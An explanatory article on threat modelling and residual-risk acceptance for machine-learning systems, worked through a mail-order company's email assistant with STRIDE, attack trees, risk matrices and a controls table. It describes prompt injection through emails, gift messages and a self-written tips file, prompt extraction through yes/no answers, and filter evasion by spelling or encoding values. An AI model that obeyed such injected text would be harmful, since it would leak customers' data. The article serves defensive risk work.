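# Threat modelling and residual risk acceptance for machine-learning systems

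## Threats, risk and the decision to accept what remains

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it, and what to do about it, preferably before the system goes live. Some risk remains whatever the builders do, and security engineers call this residual risk. Risk acceptance is the recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to run the system despite the residual risk. Both practices began with ordinary software, but organisations now apply them to systems that contain a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer.

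A mail-order company, for example, might want an AI assistant to answer its customer-service email. The assistant reads each incoming email, looks up the order and sends a reply. Before launch, staff send it 200 hostile emails, each asking for another customer's home address. It handles 197 properly but sends the address in response to the other three. The developers repeatedly reword its instructions and retest it, and the number of failures varies but never reaches zero. The assistant would save a good deal of staff time, so somebody has to decide whether to switch it on despite the remaining failures.

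### The terms, applied to the mailbox

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations. For the mail-order company, one threat is that an outsider obtains a customer's address through the assistant. A vulnerability is a condition that allows such an event to happen. The assistant is vulnerable because it sometimes acts on a sentence in a stranger's email as if the company had written it. A vulnerability harms nobody until something exploits it, and a thief cannot obtain addresses through an assistant that cannot look them up.

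Likelihood is the probability that the event happens within a stated period, and impact is the harm if it does. Quinn and colleagues call the combination exposure, which they calculate as the loss multiplied by its probability. The company's test result, three in 200, is the share of hostile emails that worked. The likelihood over a year also depends on how many hostile emails arrive. If five arrive, each with an independent 1.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 7%. If a hundred arrive, it is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%, and it is higher still if the attacker learns from the failures.

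Impact is easy to underestimate because testers see only the harm their own test caused. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommended a stricter rule for systems that act on a language model's output, which is to assume the worst that could follow from giving an attacker direct access to the system's tools. For the mailbox, that means exposure of every address the order lookup can return. Quinn and colleagues say an estimate should also include secondary losses, such as contractual penalties and lost customers.

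A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The company could add a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing an address other than the sender's own. Inherent risk is the risk without counting any controls, and residual risk is what remains after the organisation has applied them. Inherent risk is partly hypothetical because almost no organisation starts without any controls, so Quinn and colleagues mostly work with "current risk". NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry gives several definitions, one of which covers only what remains once the organisation has documented its responses and carried them out. On that definition, a control still in the developers' backlog does not reduce the residual risk.

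Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation has said in advance it will bear. Quinn and colleagues separate it from risk appetite, a broader statement that senior leaders make. In their email example, the appetite is that the service should be available for most of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption should last more than five minutes during core hours, which somebody can check. The mail-order company needs a tolerance that is equally checkable, perhaps a maximum number of disclosed addresses per year. Without one, it has no limit to compare with three in 200 and will be tempted to set the limit just above whatever the tests produced.

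The person who holds the result up against the line is the risk owner, who answers for the risk and either decides what to do about it or asks a superior to decide. (In US federal agencies the decision to let a system operate belongs to a senior official called the authorising official.)

### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

The risk owner has four possible responses. The first is to avoid the risk by making sure the event cannot happen. For the mailbox, this could mean dropping the project or launching an assistant with no access to addresses, and the organisation would forgo whatever the abandoned feature would have earned. The second is to reduce the risk (NIST's word is "mitigate") by applying controls until its likelihood or impact is low enough. The third is to transfer the risk by sharing its consequences with another party, usually an insurer. Quinn and colleagues warn that insurance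 can cover some of the financial loss but not the loss of customers' trust. The fourth is to accept the risk, which in their scheme applies to risks already within tolerance and requires no further action except monitoring.

A sample risk register in the same guide shows three of these responses, with invented figures. The theft of a PC from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, for an exposure of 7.5%, and the organisation accepts it at no cost. A natural disaster that cuts communications has an exposure of 12%, and the organisation buys insurance for $125,000. Ransomware in the financial systems scores 0.9 on both scales, and the organisation spends $3.7 million on network segmentation and better backups. The organisation accepts the risk of theft, even though it is far more likely than the disaster, because its impact is so low.

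Real decisions usually combine these responses. The mail-order company might remove payment details from the lookup, add the address check, extend its insurance, and then accept the remaining risk. If that risk still exceeds the tolerance, the risk owner has to add more controls, give up the activity, or take the matter to senior management.

From the outside, a company that has accepted a risk looks just like one that never noticed it. Both run the assistant, and both may go a year without trouble. That proves little, because severe and even obvious vulnerabilities can lie undiscovered for years when no attacker has bothered to look, as Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) observe in *Publish Your Threat Models!* Only the first company has stated the risk, given a reason for leaving it in place, and had a person with authority make that choice. A company can also notice a risk without accepting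 it. This is probably common, and happens when, for example, a tester files a ticket about the three disclosed addresses and the ticket is still open at launch.

The difference matters after launch. Quinn and colleagues want organisations to keep measuring the risks they have accepted, to check that these stay within tolerance, and an organisation won't measure a risk it never recorded. Accepting a risk also affects people who didn't agree to it, such as the customer whose address leaks. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on residual risk in autonomous systems, cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for the point that residual risk falls on end users and affected communities as well as on the organisation that deploys the system.

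### Where threat modelling came from

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) urged every product team at Microsoft to look for threats while a product was still a design. Their memo, *The threats to our products*, appeared in an internal company journal on 1 April 1999 and did not become public for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg sorted threats into six categories, whose initials spell STRIDE. Adam Shostack, who later worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, recalls in Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* that experts of the time, himself included, thought hard about a system and published their conclusions. He explains that Kohnfelder and Garg were the first to structure the search for threats so that other people could do it.

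The memo did not require teams to fix every threat. It said that denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable, was among the hardest threats to counter, and that leaving such threats alone was often reasonable, provided the team would "identify and rationalize all such cases". It applied similar reasoning to rogue administrators, against whom software could do very little. This is recognisably risk acceptance, though the memo does not require a named person to sign for the decision.

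Between 2006 and 2014, Shostack reduced threat modelling to four questions, which *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and often answers by drawing how data flows through the system. It then asks "What can go wrong?", which Shostack phrased broadly so that people who know no security jargon can join in. For each problem it finds, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?" Once the work is finished, it asks "Did we do a good job?"

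Shostack words the third question carefully so that it covers more than fixing the problem, because a team can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. The team can also decide to leave something undone. In his example, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents, and the team might conclude that securing data it will never use again is not worth the burden.

The fourth question began as a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed the bugs. Shostack now takes it to cover both effectiveness and efficiency. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, his colleagues instead ask whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack sees some use in that version but objects that it draws attention away from the long term and that "good enough" is hard to assess.

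In answering the third question, a team lists the risks it will leave alone, and in answering the fourth, it checks whether that list can be trusted. The answers don't settle whether the organisation should bear those risks. The "we" in the questions means the people doing the work, and a development team that answers all four honestly may still have no authority to expose customers' addresses to a known risk.

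### Models, agents and the configured system

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of values, which are adjusted during training on examples to improve the function's outputs. A language model is a trained model that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of one) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, building up a reply one token at a time.

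On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when the software around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface, a record of its state and a set of permissions. In the mailbox, the loop starts when the harness puts the company's instructions and the customer's email into one passage. The model outputs a request to look up an order, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the passage. The model then outputs a reply with a request to send it, and the harness sends it.

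Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants that text in material the system will process later, such as an email or a CV. David C tells risk owners to expect a residual risk of prompt injection whatever product they buy, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

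The company's three failures in 200 also reflect how the harness picks tokens. It usually draws them at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same email can get a correct reply one time and leak an address the next. A developer can set it to pick the most likely token every time, which removes most of the variation for an identical input. This does little about rewording, because an email with one sentence slightly changed is a new input and may produce a different result. Calling such a system "probabilistic" means that the same input can lead to different outputs, so a claim about its behaviour has to be about how often something happens.

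Security engineers have always dealt with probabilities, but mostly about whether an attacker will come and find the flaw. Once found, a flaw in ordinary software can usually be triggered every time, so an engineer can reproduce it, repair it and keep a test to show that it stays repaired. Timing bugs are a familiar exception. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* guidance contrasts generative systems with predictable code paths, and warns that engineers cannot reason about a single path or outcome. One successful run is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a benchmark of service tasks that involve tools, on which a system that sometimes completes a task can look much less reliable when it has to succeed on every repeat. A system that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets through eight attempts without a failure only 43% of the time.

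The model's supplier cannot say whether the mailbox assistant is safe, because that also depends on how the company sets it up. Zhu and Cai analyse a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose developers found that the commands and feedback they gave a model materially changed its results, with no change to the model. Risk can change in the same way. If the company lets the assistant look up only the sender's own orders, the attack in the tests has nothing to fetch, even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

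A risk assessment should cover the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and setting of use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise identifies a deployment by, at a minimum, the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time at which these were in force. The same agent product poses different risks with read-only credentials in a test environment than with live credentials. A supplier's assessment can serve as evidence about either deployment, but cannot replace an assessment of the deployment itself.

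Even when the object is properly defined, the person deciding may be unable to approve it. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do before it goes live, and an agent with a broad remit has no such list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many agents never get beyond experiments because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour that they cannot characterise or guarantee. The usual solution is to narrow what the agent can do until the assessment can cover it. The mail-order company could restrict its assistant to replying to customers about their own orders. The company could then describe the assistant's behaviour completely, but a customer asking about a present that someone else had ordered would have to wait for a member of staff.

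## How to build a threat model for a system that contains a machine-learning model

To build a threat model, a team sets the scope, draws how data moves through the system, lists what is worth protecting and who might attack it, then enumerates and ranks the threats. A team that has done this for a website already knows how to do most of it. But in a system with a machine-learning model, one component acts on text that strangers write, and nobody can predict exactly what it will do.

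The example here is the mail-order company's assistant as its developers first proposed it, with access to every order. The company rents the model from a supplier, which runs it on its own computers. As the assistant works, it updates a tips file of recurring problems and their answers, and the harness adds this file to every passage. The developers also want the supplier to fine-tune the model (train it further) on three years of the company's correspondence with customers.

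### Scope, data flows and trust boundaries

The scope is what the team will examine itself rather than leave to somebody else. In *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Ward and Harguess (2025) threat-modelled an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. They identified the assistant's purpose and parts before looking for places to attack it. For the mailbox, the scope runs from when an email arrives to when the reply is sent. It includes the tips file, the order database and the supplier's service, but not the company's website.

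Renting a model puts part of the system outside the company's control. The *AI Security Overview* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, divides responsibility according to how an organisation gets its model. The supplier of a hosted model secures the model and its servers, while the customer is responsible for its prompts, its data, its tools' permissions and how the output is used. An organisation that runs someone else's model on its own machines must also check the model's files and keep the installation patched. One that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data. Fine-tuning a hosted model falls in between, so the developers' proposal would make the company partly responsible for three years of letters as training data, where it now only stores them.

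The team then draws a data-flow diagram. This shows the people and outside systems that send or receive data, the processes that handle it, the places that store it, and arrows for the data moving between them. Written out, the mailbox's arrows are:

1. A customer's email arrives from the internet and reaches the harness.
2. The harness puts the company's instructions, the tips file and the email into one passage.
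3. The passage goes to the supplier's model.
4. The model's output comes back as a request to look up an order, add a tip or send a reply.
5. The harness carries out the request.
6. The result of any lookup joins the passage, and the model runs again.

A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and at each crossing the team asks what the receiving side checks. Engineers used to ordinary software would draw one boundary at step 1, where the email comes in, and another around the supplier. Step 5 also crosses a trust boundary, because a sentence in the email can determine the request that the harness carries out. These engineers might well treat that step as internal, since the request comes from a component the company pays for.

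At the security consultancy NCC Group, nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, proposed treating the model itself as a potential threat actor. The rule that follows is to deny the model any asset that the designers would not hand to an attacker, above all when the model reads untrusted data. nccdavid tells designers to consider how trust flows through an application but gives no step-by-step procedure. For the mailbox, a team could go through the passage and write down who might have put text in each part of it:

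- The developers wrote the company's instructions.
- Anyone at all could have written the email.
- The tips file looks internal, but the assistant writes it after reading emails, so anyone could have influenced that too.
- An order record includes the gift message, which a customer typed.

The model's output deserves only as much trust as the least trusted of these authors. If the model requests an order lookup, the team can treat the request as if it came from a stranger and ask whether it would let a stranger look up that order.

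Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* likewise treats prompt assembly (step 2 here) as a separate security boundary. It warns that many AI systems fail between components more often than at their obvious edges. It also tells teams to diagram the system as it really operates, because design documents tend to simplify. Ward and Harguess suggest deriving a diagram from the source code and other technical material if none exists.

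### Assets and attackers

Most teams would list the customer records and passwords as the assets the mailbox needs to protect. The model adds several less familiar ones. Its weights, the numerical values that training produces, belong to the supplier, but a fine-tuned copy could retain details from the company's letters. The training data can leak, and anyone who alters it can alter the model's behaviour. The company's instructions may reveal how large a refund the assistant can offer. The tips file influences every later reply. The tool permissions are probably more useful to a thief than the model itself, because they give access to the order database.

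In its guidance, Microsoft also counts as assets users' safety, their trust, and the correctness of what the system tells them. It notes that teams often under-protect such abstract assets, and suggests asking which actions the system should never take. The mailbox assistant, for example, should never send one customer's address to another or tell a customer that a recalled product is safe.

nccdavid points out that a machine-learning model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same system, so it appears in several places in the threat model. The mailbox's developers rely on the model as a control when they write "never reveal an address" into its instructions. A team that lists it only as an asset won't notice that the developers rely on it this way.

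The next list covers the attackers and the access each one has. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers of predictive models (those that classify or forecast) partly by what they control. An attacker might control some of the training data or its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs to the finished model. The weakest attackers can only send queries and see the answers, and everyone with an email account has that much access to the mailbox.

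Threat modellers also classify attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its insides, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Keeping a prompt secret may not limit attackers to the black-box case. As nccdavid notes, attackers who can guess the prompt can run a copy of a publicly available model and rehearse without alerting anyone. If the company rents its model, an attacker can often rent the same one.

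Insiders need their own line in the threat model. In Ward and Harguess's account of how someone might poison a document assistant, an outsider must complete five preparatory steps, including reconnaissance and building the means of attack, but an employee skips them all. The employee may not mean any harm, since uploading an unvetted document is enough. At the mail-order company, an employee could paste a customer's seemingly helpful suggestion into the tips file.

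### STRIDE, category by category

A team using STRIDE looks for six kinds of threat at each component and arrow: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. All six apply to the mailbox, though the model changes what some of them look like.

Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. An attacker can forge the From line of an email so that the harness treats the sender as a real customer. An email might also contain a paragraph laid out like the company's own instructions, which the model may treat as genuine.

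Tampering is changing data or code without permission. In ordinary software, an attacker has to break in to do this, for instance to edit an order record. If the system contains a model, the attacker may not need to break in, because the system collects text from outsiders and learns from it. For example, a fraudster can tamper with the assistant by writing to it and getting a false entry into the tips file.

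A repudiation threat is that someone can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise. The mail server's log will record that the assistant sent a particular reply with the company's credentials, but not which sentence prompted it. To find out, the company needs the whole passage as the model received it, along with the version of the model and the prompt.

Information disclosure covers the leaked address and also leaks in small pieces, which are easy to overlook when a model is involved. Even a system that shows users only a yes or a no can leak information this way. nccdavid describes a system that tells users only whether their joke is funny. An attacker instructs it to answer "funny" if the first word of its secret prompt begins with a letter from A to M, and reconstructs the prompt by repeating such questions.

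An attacker could cause a denial of service by flooding the mailbox, as with any mail server, but a model also costs money every time it runs. A few thousand very long emails might exhaust the month's budget while every server keeps working normally.

Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that the system did not grant. Prompt injection through the mailbox usually belongs in this category. A stranger has permission only to send an email, but the right email lets them use the order lookup. Security engineers call the assistant a confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

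### An attack tree for the address leak

STRIDE helps a team identify a broad range of threats. To examine one of them in depth, the team can draw an attack tree, a technique that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches break it into the steps the attacker would have to achieve. A step may require all of its parts or only one of them.

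```
GOAL: obtain another customer's address  (A, B or C is enough)

A. Make the assistant find it and send it  (needs A1 to A4)
   A1. Get an instruction into the passage  (any one)
       - in the email itself
       - in the gift message on an order
       - in the tips file, through an earlier email
   A2. The model requests the victim's order
   A3. The lookup returns it
   A4. The reply leaves with the address in it

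B. Pose as the victim  (needs both)
   B1. Forge the victim's address in the From line
   B2. Have the reply go to the attacker's own mailbox

C. Read the address where the system keeps it  (any one)
   - in the logs of past passages
   - by questioning the fine-tuned model
```

The tree is useful for checking which attacks a proposed control would stop. If the company lets the assistant look up only the sender's own orders, that blocks branch A at A3 but not branch B, where the harness identifies the attacker as the customer. The rule that blocks any address but the sender's own also fails against branch B. Both controls depend on the From line, which is easy to forge unless the mail server authenticates senders. The team might never have examined that line if it had thought only about the model.

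In a tree for ordinary software, each step at the bottom is usually either possible or impossible for a given attacker, or it has a cost. A2, by contrast, works some of the time, and the attacker can keep trying. The company's 1.5% is an estimate for the whole of branch A, and only for the kinds of email its staff thought to write. A team also can't safely multiply separate probabilities for A2 and A4, because success at one step makes success at the other more likely. The email that gets the model to fetch the address can also contain instructions for getting the address past a filter, and nccdavid mentions attackers who have the model spell a censored value one letter at a time or encode it.

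### What the AI catalogues add

A team can only look for attacks it has heard of, and six kinds of attack on models come up in nearly every catalogue:

- Poisoning means inserting or altering training examples, or changing the model's parameters, so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Evasion means crafting an input that a finished model gets wrong, as when altered road signs make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit.
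- Model extraction means querying a model many times and using the answers to build a copy.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. That matters when being in the data is itself sensitive, as it would be for a set of criminal records.
- Model inversion reconstructs the content of training records from the model's outputs.
- Prompt injection, unlike evasion, relies on instructions hidden in the input and not on misleading data.

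Vassilev and colleagues define standard terms and classify attacks by the type of AI system, its life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This classification helps a team notice gaps, such as a list of threats that covers the running system but not its training. (NIST has flagged an error on the page where the taxonomy's attack index starts, so anyone copying identifiers from it should look for a correction.) They also warn that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers can offer. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

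ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, with countermeasures and case studies. The September 2025 release held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). It also began to record the level of evidence for each technique, starting with "feasible" for those that have worked only in a research setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by the following spring the catalogue had moved to monthly releases, and a project with 16 companies had helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The paper also describes a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. This helps with ranking threats, but evidence that a technique works somewhere is a poor guide to how often anyone will try it on a mail-order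 company.

ATLAS also helps a team trace an attack from start to finish. MITRE (2026) applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the attack flow, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers depend on.

OWASP's AI Exchange is the most practical of the three for deciding which threats to leave out. It takes a team through questions about who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system adds outside data to the input and whether the model can trigger actions. Each answer adds or removes threats. For example, a team whose training data isn't sensitive can skip model inversion. OWASP rates membership inference and model inversion as typically a low to zero risk for generative AI, and it criticises the many protections against threats that effectively don't matter.

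OWASP uses a test, which it credits to Simon Willison, for whether an agent can leak data. Sensitive data can escape if an attacker can get text into the model's input, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data where the attacker will see it. If any of the three is missing, prompt injection cannot cause that particular harm. The email assistant as first proposed meets all three conditions, and it could hardly do its job without the first and third.

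All three catalogues focus on attackers. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures such as inaccuracy when nobody is attacking, and OWASP leaves ordinary wrong answers out of its threat selection, so neither would prompt a team to ask what happens when the assistant is simply mistaken. OWASP also covers only threats to AI-specific assets and expects teams to look elsewhere for the rest. Microsoft does ask teams to model accidents, such as users overestimating what a system can do, using its output for something its designers never intended, or accepting a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot.

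### The mailbox's threats

By combining these methods, the company produces a list like the one below. The list is short because the team kept only threats for which it could name a route through this system.

| Threat | Who causes it | Route | STRIDE category | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in an email makes the assistant send another customer's address | Any stranger | Email, order lookup, reply | Elevation of privilege, then information disclosure | Exposure of every address in the order database |
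| A forged sender receives a real customer's order details | Someone who knows the customer's email address | From line, order lookup, reply | Spoofing | A stalker learns where the customer lives |
| An email plants a false refund hotline in the tips file | A fraudster | Email, tips file, later replies | Tampering | Many customers read their card details to the fraudster |
| The company cannot show what caused a disputed reply | A customer or employee who denies responsibility | Incomplete logs | Repudiation | The company pays false claims and cannot find the fault |
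| The fine-tuned model repeats a past customer's details | Any stranger, or nobody | Old letters, model, reply | Information disclosure | Private correspondence reaches outsiders |
| Thousands of very long emails run up the supplier's bill | A vandal | Email, model | Denial of service | The service stops until someone approves more money |
| A customer talks the assistant into promising a refund that company policy rules out | An ordinary customer | Email, reply | None | Repeated losses as the trick spreads |
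| The assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use | Nobody | A question, missing product information, reply | None | A house fire |

An analyst using ordinary STRIDE would probably miss the refund threat, because the customer manipulated the assistant's judgement, which ordinary software doesn't have. The customer is who they claim to be, no record changes without permission, and the assistant is allowed to write replies. The analyst could classify the threat as tampering or elevation of privilege afterwards, but none of STRIDE's six questions would have led them to it.

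The heater threat involves no attacker. The customer asks a sensible question, the product information in the passage doesn't mention the recall, and the model produces a fluent answer anyway. The threat belongs in the table even if, as a security team might say, product safety should handle it, because whoever accepts the assistant's remaining risk also accepts this one.

### Ranking, and the trouble with risk matrices

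Teams usually rank threats with a likelihood-impact matrix. They rate each threat from 1 to 5 on both scales, multiply the two ratings, and colour the result green, amber or red. OWASP describes such a heat map as common practice, and Ward and Harguess also multiply likelihood by impact to score the risk of their document assistant before controls. The matrix is quick to use and gets people to discuss threats they would otherwise pass over, but it has serious faults as a ranking method.

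One fault comes from the width of the bands. Suppose a likelihood of 3 means one to ten events a year, and an impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 per event. One event a year costing $10,000 and ten events a year costing $100,000 each would then fall in the same cell, though the second risk is a hundred times as large.

The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means 0.1 to 1 events a year, a likelihood of 4 means 10 to 100, and an impact of 5 means more than $1 million. A threat that occurs 0.9 times a year and costs $2 million each time scores 2 × 5 = 10, with an expected loss of $1.8 million a year. Another threat occurs 12 times a year and costs $15,000 each time, which rates an impact of 3. It scores 4 × 3 = 12, with an expected loss of $180,000 a year. The matrix ranks the second threat higher, although its expected loss is a tenth as large.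 The ratings are labels for ranges, so their product does not measure any quantity.

Microsoft objects to multiplying likelihood by impact for a different reason. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide service, so a small probability gives false comfort. Counting expected events per year instead of probability per interaction would fix that error, but not the pressure to dismiss a severe threat as unlikely, which also worries Microsoft. Its guidance uses impact to decide which threats come first and likelihood to decide how to respond to each. A rare but severe failure may be left to people to review and escalate, while a frequent one needs automated controls.

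Likelihood is also the number a team knows least about. The team can use tests to estimate the share of hostile emails that succeed, but not how many will arrive. Whether ten or ten thousand arrive each year matters far more than any plausible refinement of the 1.5% estimate.

According to OWASP, the number of attempts depends on factors including how many potential attackers there are, what they want, what tools and money they have, how easily they can reach the system, and whether they risk getting caught. OWASP also lists data on past incidents and attempts, which a new system doesn't have. Old data is also misleading because attackers respond to what they learn. The mailbox might receive no hostile emails for a year and then hundreds in the week after somebody posts a working example online. Counts from the logs will also be too low, because an attempt that succeeds quietly looks like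 ordinary correspondence.

A team can make some progress without estimating the number of hostile emails. If the company has decided to tolerate one leaked address a year, a leak rate of 1.5% per hostile email uses that up at about 67 emails. The team then has to judge only whether the mailbox might receive more than 67 in a year, which people can often agree on even when they can't agree on a forecast. For a public email address, the answer is fairly obviously yes.

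The mailbox's list, ranked by impact, starts with the heater, the addresses exposed by injection or forgery, and the false refund hotline. The unauthorised refunds and the supplier's bill come last, even though they may be the most frequent, because each event costs little and the company would notice the losses as they added up.

### FRAME, a scoring system built on published attacks

Some researchers have tried to replace the team's guesses with data. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates nearly the whole assessment. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire about one chosen attacker, and software then scores a long list of attacks on machine-learning models.

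Each attack depends on certain conditions, such as being able to alter training data or see the model's confidence in its answers. The questionnaire rates each condition from 0 to 1, and FRAME multiplies the relevant ratings to get the attack's feasibility. It puts the result on a logarithmic scale and stretches that to run from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible. The success rate comes from a dataset of published experiments, with more weight on those that resemble the system in question. Impact rises with the number of harms an attack causes and their severity. For an attack that works in only one way, digitally or physically, the calculation is:

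likelihood = feasibility × published success rate

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems from different organisations, including an email malware filter, a satellite communications system and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. For the review ranker, they chose an attacker who poses as a buyer. The highest-scoring threat, at 5.984 out of 10, was the attacker submitting variations of a review and watching which ones rise up the page. Attempts to slow the system down scored below 3. Across the six systems, attacks that corrupt a model's output generally ranked highest, though privacy mattered more than usual for the email filter because of regulation and the sensitivity of email.

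The people who ran these systems agreed with the rankings, and three experts in attacks on machine learning gave FRAME's overall accuracy an average of 9 out of 10. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the system owners and experts judged the rankings after seeing them, and agreeing with a sensible list is much easier than producing the same one independently. Nobody compared the scores with real incidents. The underlying dataset also contains errors. A language model extracted its records from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

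The formula also omits how often anyone will attempt the attack, so "likelihood" means roughly the chance that someone who tries will succeed. Because feasibility is scaled between the least and most feasible attacks on the list, the easiest attack gets a 1 however hard it is. A score of 6 for one system and 3 for another therefore doesn't mean that the first carries twice the risk.

The calculation for controls has a more serious problem: it applies a success rate to a score that already includes one. To show the effect of retraining the review ranker to resist manipulation, Shapira and colleagues multiplied its top score of 5.984 by the 30% success rate that attacks achieve after such retraining, which gave 1.795. If an attack scores 6 with a success rate of 60%, and retraining halves that rate to 30%, the score should halve to 3, but multiplying by 30% gives 1.8. This method understates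 the remaining risk unless the attack originally succeeded every time.

A simpler objection for the mailbox is that FRAME's list of attacks does not include prompt injection. FRAME suits conventional models that classify or rank things, but even for these a team should treat the score as a reason to investigate an attack rather than as a measurement.

### How weak threat models give themselves away

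The easiest fault to recognise is a generic list. If the list would fit any chatbot once the product's name is deleted, its writers probably copied a catalogue and stopped there. The company can't act on "Prompt injection: high" because, unlike "A stranger's email can cause a lookup of any order", it doesn't identify the arrow in the diagram where the company could intervene.

A diagram with a single box marked "AI" is another bad sign. OWASP warns that security reviews become difficult when a team treats the AI as one component, because the product is a collection of data, models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and ordinary infrastructure. In the mailbox, a single box would hide the tips file and the route through it from one person's email to another person's reply. The box is also usually drawn inside the trust boundary, so nobody asks what the harness checks before it acts.

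Ignorance explains some of this, although the best-known evidence is dated. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2021 interview study of machine-learning practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues. Almost two thirds of the interviewees rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. The interviews took place before most organisations had built a language model into any of their systems, and awareness of prompt injection in particular must have grown since.

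Another finding in Appel's review may be less outdated. Researchers mostly studied evasion, while practitioners worried more about poisoning and model theft. Researchers also tended to examine a model alone, although practitioners had to secure the system around it. FRAME's dataset is similarly skewed. More than 80% of its records concern attacks that corrupt a model's output, and 56% of the papers are about computer vision. A team that ranks threats by how much research has been published on them will adopt the researchers' priorities.

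There is little recent evidence on how teams threat-model these systems. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviews had an open format because it was unclear whether or how these teams used language models. Among the earlier studies in its comparison, the three that covered more than one organisation had 17 to 21 participants each, and none of the three dealt with generative AI. This research concerns defenders who use AI as a tool, so it bears only indirectly on people who secure a product with a model inside it.

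Untested assumptions are harder to spot than a generic list or a single box, because they seldom appear in the document. The mailbox's threat model might depend on the assumptions that the From line identifies the customer, that the supplier filters out hostile instructions, and that only sensible advice gets into the tips file. The document should list each assumption, who checked it and how. A member of staff could test the first in an afternoon by forging a colleague's address, asking the assistant where the colleague's parcel is going, and seeing whether it answers.

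## Choosing controls, and why they leave more risk in AI systems

Once the mail-order company has ranked its threats, it picks a response to each, starting with the worst. It should also write down the risk that remains after each response, because few controls remove a threat completely and some create a new one.

| Threat, worst first | Response | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says a recalled heater is safe | Reduce: code adds the recall notice to any reply about a recalled product | Products the code fails to recognise, and hazards that nobody has recalled yet |
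| An email makes the assistant send another customer's address | Reduce: the lookup returns only the sender's own orders | An assistant that is as easy to mislead as before |
| A forged sender receives a customer's order details | Reduce: the mail server rejects senders it cannot authenticate | Thieves who have broken into a customer's real mailbox |
| An email plants a false refund hotline in the tips file | Avoid: only staff can edit the file | An employee who pastes in a stranger's tip |
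| The fine-tuned model repeats a past customer's details | Avoid: the company drops the fine-tuning | Nothing by this route, though replies may be clumsier |
| The company cannot show what caused a disputed reply | Reduce: the harness logs every passage in full | Another store of customers' addresses to protect |
| A customer talks the assistant into promising a refund | Accept, up to a stated yearly loss | The whole risk, which grows if the trick spreads |
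| Long emails run up the supplier's bill | Reduce: a daily spending cap | A vandal who uses up the cap and stops the service for the day |

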